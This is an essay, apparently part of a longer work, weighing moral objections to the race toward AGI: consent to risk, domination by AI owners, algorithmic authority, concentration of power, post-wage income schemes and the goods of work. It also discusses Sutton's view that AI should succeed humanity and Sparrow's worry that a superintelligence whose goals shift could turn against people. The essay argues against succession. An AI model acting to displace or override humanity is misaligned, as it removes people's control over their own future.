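Nobody asked most of the world's people whether they want AGI. Even if the race made almost everyone richer, the companies and governments running it might still wrong people by exposing them to danger without their agreement, by leaving them dependent on others, or by putting machines in authority over them. These objections could hold even if racing were rational and every participant benefited.

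### Consent and the right to impose a risk

The objection from consent runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless they agree to it, or unless nobody could reasonably object to a principle that allows it.
2. Those who race to AGI expose everyone to a risk of death, and many people to the loss of their livelihood.
3. Most people have not agreed, and some could reasonably object.
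4. So those who race wrong them.

The second half of the first premise comes from contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Without it, the argument would also rule out air travel, because airlines fly over people who never agreed to the risk that a plane will fall on them. Contractualists can accept air travel because the risk is tiny and a ban would greatly burden other people.

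Contractualists compare people's objections one by one and don't let small benefits to many people outweigh a grave harm to one. They disagree about whether to judge those objections by people's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens to them. Suppose a vaccine saves ten million children from going deaf in one ear but kills one child in a million. Ten children die so that others can hear better, but every child may have had better prospects with the vaccine. Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015).

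By Frick's standard, even a risk of extinction could be acceptable if taking it improved each person's prospects. That would depend heavily on age, as in the earlier example based on Bostrom's work, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The table shows two people's chances of living to see a successful launch. The younger has a 0.5% chance of dying from other causes each year, and the older has a 10% chance.

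| Launch date | Younger person | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| After 7 years | 73% | 36% |
| After 23 years | 85% | 8% |

Launching now lowers the younger person's chance of survival by 35 percentage points compared with their best date, and waiting 23 years lowers the older person's by 42. With a launch after seven years, neither person is more than 14 points below their best. A contractualist who considered only these two people's survival would therefore choose a delay of about seven years over an immediate launch or a very long delay.

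A developer who chose the date this way still wouldn't have asked anyone. The method also does less to justify job losses, because a translator already knows that she is more likely than a plumber to lose her living to AI. She can object before anything happens, unless the developers or the state promise to compensate her.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which accompanied the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, is some evidence of what Americans would say if somebody did ask them. In February 2026, 1,004 likely US voters chose between two statements, which the institute summarises roughly like this:

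- **Statement A (80%).** AI serves people and does not replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents power from concentrating, children, relationships and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for the harm they cause.
- **Statement B (10%).** AI progresses fast and without heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

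The wording probably helped Statement A, which combines at least six popular aims. Someone who cared only about protecting children had a reason to choose it. Statement B mentions none of the reasons people give for moving fast, such as new medicines, cheaper goods or staying ahead of China. It doesn't mention replacing people either, so we can't tell from the 80% how many voters object to replacement in particular, since somebody might want strict rules and still be happy for AI to do most jobs.

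Different wording would probably have narrowed the gap, but it seems very unlikely that it would have reversed it. Both Trump and Harris voters preferred Statement A by large margins, and on a narrower question, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, while 9% disagreed. Still, the result is not a refusal on behalf of humanity, because it covers one country and a majority can't give or withhold consent for everyone else.

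### Living well at someone else's mercy

Suppose the owners of AI turned out to be generous, and everyone had a large income and could do as they liked. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people could still be unfree. Isaiah Berlin had compared freedom to a choice in which every door is open, including the doors a person doesn't want to use. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could close one at will. A slave with a kindly master may do as he pleases every day of his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit makes the same point about workers whose employer can fire them at will. He calls this condition domination, and the objection to the race follows from it:

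1. People are free only if nobody can interfere at will in their basic choices, such as what to say, where to live and whom to associate with.
2. If nobody needed people's work, those who control AI could interfere in these choices at will, for example by cutting off their income.
3. So people would be unfree, however well the controllers treated them.

Inequality alone doesn't amount to domination. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he accepts that some free people will have private planes while others do not. If courts could reliably force AI owners to respect everyone's rights and keep paying what they owed, the owners could be a thousand times richer than everyone else without dominating them. The second premise is therefore a claim about how well the law would protect people once they had lost their economic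 leverage.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligent AI. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. Designing an AI that always wants to help people would not solve the problem, because it could still harm them if its wishes changed. Sparrow thinks people would keep their freedom only if the AI *could not* act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and warns that an AI with permanently fixed goals might keep a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

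In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that by Pettit's standard nobody who lives in society is free. He imagines a village in India where people of higher castes used to attack Dalits, members of the lowest castes, for drawing water from the shared well. Every villager has since rejected the caste system, and a young Dalit now fetches water without thinking of danger. But his neighbours could still overpower him together, and only their convictions stop them. By Pettit's standard, a slave who has a kindly master is still not free, so the young man isn't free just because his neighbours mean him well. The same is true of kings and generals, since enough people acting together could overpower anyone.

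If Simpson is right, people would be unfree with or without AI, so their lack of freedom is no special objection to it. Simpson considers and rejects the reply that someone who needs unwilling helpers can't interfere at will, so no single villager dominates the young man. Even if this reply fails as a defence of Pettit, AI would change a ruler's need for willing helpers, since automated security forces would not refuse orders. Pettit also holds that domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. Replacing the police would make interference much easier, and so increase domination, even if nobody was perfectly free beforehand.

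Critics such as Gerald Gaus make the related complaint that Pettit's view leads to absurd results because it counts threats so remote that people barely feel them. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* tries to answer this complaint. The complaint has some force against worries about a superintelligence that is guaranteed to be friendly, but much less against worries about companies, which often change their leaders, owners and terms of service.

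Domination is easier to reduce when people can leave. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a few private firms are writing the rules of American life while the people who live under them have "no exit and no voice". It proposes that local bodies run systems that people can leave, taking their data with them. Being able to leave would give customers some power over each company, but not much over the AI industry as a whole if they couldn't live without AI.

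### Authority that nobody can question

Suppose an algorithm decides who receives disability benefit, and makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that its decisions may still lack legitimacy, which public bodies need if they are to have the right to coerce people:

1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
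2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's chances to do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as a model for what could happen in government. Software there assigns each item to wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kettles, and workers can't find anything unless the software directs them. They know the system is meant to save space and time, but they can't follow how it works. He thinks knowing the purpose is not enough when the state uses force. If a tax agency uses software to pick people to investigate, those people must be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on.

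Danaher gives several reasons why it is difficult to make the software easier to understand: companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that no person wrote, and each new algorithm builds on many others. If only a few experts could understand the software, power would pass to them, which he also considers a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher thinks algorithms can produce better results and may be fairer, so he doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of them. He cites Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may distrust automated profiling because they could count on human officials to be biased in their favour. He accepts that software can copy human biases but thinks careful designers might be able to reduce them.

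Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that secrecy or complexity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of what rulers owe the public. On his view, algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the way that human rulers do, so critics would need another reason to call rule by algorithm illegitimate. But a minister who hands benefit decisions to software still owes claimants an explanation, and she fails to meet her own obligation if she can't give one because nobody understands the software.

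In place of a full explanation, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends publishing stable principles for what a system will and will not do, sending short letters of reasons in plain language, and giving people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These would help a claimant harmed by a mistake, but might do little for one who thought the rule itself was unfair. If a letter says that she would have qualified with an income $200 lower, she learns how to satisfy the rule but not whether it makes sense. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both such explanations and transparency about the software leave citizens dependent on others. She favours explanations that help the public examine how officials use their power.

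Some decisions may need to be made by a human being, however well a machine could explain them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) puts decisions about basic rights, coercion and irreversible harm in a "non-delegable core", because authority must trace back to a person who can bear responsibility. One reply is that people wrote the rules the machine applies. That seems good enough for a parking fine but less convincing for a prison sentence, where the legislators could not have foreseen the facts of the case and nobody who knew the facts made the decision. This objection to the race is narrower than the one about domination, because it would keep judges and some officials in their roles but not accountants.

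### Myerson on fewer people running larger organisations

Roger Myerson, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2007, is concerned about the people whom large organisations need. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the pandemic, when some people could work from home over the internet while others had to go out and look after things in person. He calls them networkers and caretakers. The networkers were the lucky ones then, but an AI system can learn from records of what they read and write, so theirs are the jobs most at risk. His argument about power has four steps:

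1. Motors replaced human muscles, while fast long-distance communication made human brains more useful, so in the 20th century many more people processed information for large organisations.
2. The large, educated middle class in these jobs may have helped democracy to spread.
3. AI replaces human intelligence, so a smaller number of people could direct even larger organisations.
4. So AI could concentrate power around the world and undermine political institutions.

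The second step is the most speculative, and Myerson says only that the middle class "may have contributed". Educated clerks and managers have also worked for dictatorships. But the gradual disempowerment argument is a simpler reason to expect the same result, since a minister who needs 100 officials instead of 10,000 has far fewer people to persuade.

AI could also spread power. A town council that cannot afford a team of lawyers and engineers might get equally good advice from AI and stop deferring to the national government. A small firm might do without the specialists who give its larger rivals an advantage. But companies now leave many decisions to local managers because the managers know things that headquarters does not, and AI could send that knowledge to headquarters, which could then make the decisions itself. Whether power becomes more concentrated overall depends on which of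 these effects is larger and on how many people have access to good AI.

Myerson's remedy is to strengthen local democracy. *Local agency costs of political centralization* (Myerson, 2021) models a ruler who appoints local officials. The ruler may keep an official who steals from public services if the official passes on part of the money. He cares about poor services only when they lead residents to invest less, which reduces his tax revenue. If most of that revenue came from data centres, residents would lose even this influence, unless they could punish the official themselves. Myerson has also argued that in local government, leaders can prove to voters that they use power responsibly.

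These are good reasons to protect local elections, but a mayor can't do much about a company that sells AI worldwide. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, because people will have less reason to develop their intelligence when employers pay less for it. The subsidy would keep more people able to run things, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to let them do so.

### Sharing out income without wages

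Most people currently get their share of what the economy produces through wages. In Restrepo's model, labour's share shrinks towards zero after AGI, so income would have to reach people in some other way. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that who owns AI is part of how the economy produces things, not something to correct afterwards. Philosophers have defended several arrangements, which differ as much in the power they give people as in the money.

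The simplest is a basic income. Suppose 100 workers earn 1 each, as in the earlier example, and compute earns 10,000 for a handful of owners. If the owners kept investing, a 10% tax on their income would pay each worker 10, raising each worker's income from 1 to 11. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Philippe Van Parijs argues that freedom requires both the right and the means to do what one might want to do, so a just society should pay everyone the highest unconditional income it can sustain.

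The standard objection to a basic income is that it would let people who could work but would rather surf live off other people's labour. John Rawls thought that surfers should support themselves. Van Parijs answers that much of what people earn is a gift, since it comes from nature, from earlier generations or from the luck of holding a scarce job, and everyone has a claim to a share of it. AGI would make his case stronger, because if machines did nearly all the work, surfers would hardly be living off anyone's labour.

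A basic income gives people a living but no control over where the money comes from. If a new government cut the tax from 10% to 1%, each worker's income would fall from 11 to 2, and a strike would achieve nothing. On Pettit's account, the workers would be free only if they had some other way to stop the government from making such a cut.

A second arrangement spreads ownership. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the economist James Meade imagined an automated economy in which a few people own the machines and many of the others become their servants. He wanted to distribute private property much more widely and combine it with some public ownership. Rawls adopted the idea of a "property-owning democracy" from Meade. Rawls objected that a welfare state lets a small class own nearly all productive property and only afterwards helps the people who end up with little.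 In a property-owning democracy, people start out with property and skills, so the rich can't easily control the economy and, through it, politics.

With equal ownership, each worker in the example would have an income of 101, and a court could protect their shares against a hostile government. But Rawls wanted to spread skills as well as ownership, and AGI would make skills worth much less. People who needed cash might also sell their shares, so ownership could become concentrated again within a generation unless the law limited sales or taxed large inheritances. Even if ownership stayed widespread, a million small shareholders seldom control a company's managers.

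In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, Girishankar (2026) proposes an American version, an "AI Homestead" policy. It would help the middle class rely less on wages and more on wealth by treating people's data as an asset, helping them start businesses and giving communities access to compute. It also relies on teaching people new skills, which helps while AI still complements workers but would help them much less after AGI.

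The third arrangement is for the public to own the compute. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) lists public or cooperative ownership of AGI alongside basic income and taxes on capital. Nobody could sell their share, and voters could decide how to use the machines as well as who got the money. But they would need to keep control of the government. If the government paid out everything, each worker would again have 101. A ruler who kept half would leave them 51 each and have 5,000 to spend on staying in power, much as rulers used oil money after they nationalised oil. Dividing the compute among regions or independent funds would reduce this danger.

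All three arrangements apply only within national borders. A country with no AI companies has little AI income to tax and few AI shares to distribute, and taking over its own data centres would not bring in profits that go to California. Workers also need political strength to win any of these arrangements. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026) argues that displacement will make organising labour both harder and more necessary, which is a reason to settle ownership early.

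### What people would lose besides money

A dividend could replace people's wages but not everything else they get from working. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four such goods: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. They argue that a just society must care about who gets these goods, as well as who gets the income. Ruan adds that work structures people's time and gives them bargaining power. Myerson thinks people find dignity in work like that of the respected adults they grew up around, so the loss of a community's jobs may harm the next generation too.

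Danaher worries more about machines that govern people than about machines that do their jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for many people and getting worse, because employers have too much power over them and jobs are insecure and take over the rest of life. He would welcome the end of paid work and thinks people could find much of what they need in games, by which he means activities in which people accept unnecessary obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. Golfers, for example, use a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole.

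Gheaus and Herzog's case depends partly on most people having to spend so much of their lives at work. If they had more free time, they could look for excellence, community and recognition in choirs and sports clubs. Some evidence suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from its stigma. Using German survey data, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. If nobody was expected to work, being without a job might hurt much less.

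Contributing to society is harder to replace, because a contribution has to make a difference to somebody. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom says that if technology could do everything, people would no longer need to exercise to stay healthy or study to learn, and a robot might be better than a parent at bringing up a child. He thinks life could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set one another goals that only a person can achieve. For example, if your friend wants you rather than a machine to sing at her wedding, your singing makes a difference that no machine could make.

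This gives people a way to matter to those who know them, but they probably would not matter to strangers as a nurse or an electrician does now. Some people would badly miss mattering to strangers, while others would not miss it at all. The loss is real, but it is a weak reason to make everyone keep working, since many existing jobs also offer little excellence, community or recognition.

### The liberty to build and to buy

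Defenders of the race can also appeal to freedom. Nobody forces people to subscribe to ChatGPT, and an employer who stops buying someone's labour takes nothing that belonged to them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that the winner of a competition gains from other people's loss, but the losers have no right to be protected from this kind of disappointment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a million fans who each pay a little extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain becomes rich, but in Nozick's view nobody can fairly complain, because the fans chose to give him their own money. If AI developers become rich in the same way, a government that stops them also prevents patients from consulting an AI doctor.

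This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks replacing a worker is wrong in itself. A baker has no right to customers, so people who prefer bread from the machine next door do him no injustice by buying it. But the argument covers only exchanges among people who agree to them. Someone who has never used AI could still die in a catastrophe it caused. Nozick himself allowed a society to prohibit very risky activities if it compensated those the ban disadvantaged.

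Nozick also put a limit on property rights. Nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. If AI companies bought up so much land and energy that other people could no longer afford to live, the owners would have exceeded their rights even if every purchase had been voluntary. On Nozick's principles, then, the freedom to build and buy protects much of today's AI business, but it doesn't give developers the right to risk other people's lives.

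### Whether AI should succeed humanity

A few defenders would accept complete replacement. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argues that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that nobody governs the whole world, researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In his view, people can choose whether to see these beings as their offspring and be proud of them. Sparrow notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier called future AIs our "mind children".

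Even if every step of Sutton's argument were true, it would show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Similarly, the fact that everyone will die is no reason to welcome death sooner. The first step is also weaker than it looks, since states have limited nuclear weapons and human cloning without a world government.

The moral case needs a further claim, that the successors' lives would be worth at least as much as ours. Intelligence alone wouldn't give their lives that worth. If they felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with machinery and scientific discoveries that nobody would enjoy. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling a machine "superhuman" for solving problems faster, since this leaves out the ability to feel, to reflect on oneself and to care about others. She was confident that the AI of the time was "dark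 inside". Nobody knows whether later systems will be, and that uncertainty is a reason against handing them the future.

If the successors did have rich and happy lives, preferring humans might seem a prejudice like racism. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. Bernard Williams answered this kind of charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, arguing that people may stand by one another without first showing that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe. A mother who saves her own child before a cleverer one hasn't made a mistake about the children's value.

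The comparison with offspring also counts against Sutton's view. Parents usually choose to have children, and they hope to live alongside them for decades. A father can be proud of his daughter and still object if she throws him out of his house. If AI minds have valuable lives, that is a reason to let them exist, but not to let them replace humanity. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so AI minds could use almost all the rest without taking anything people need.
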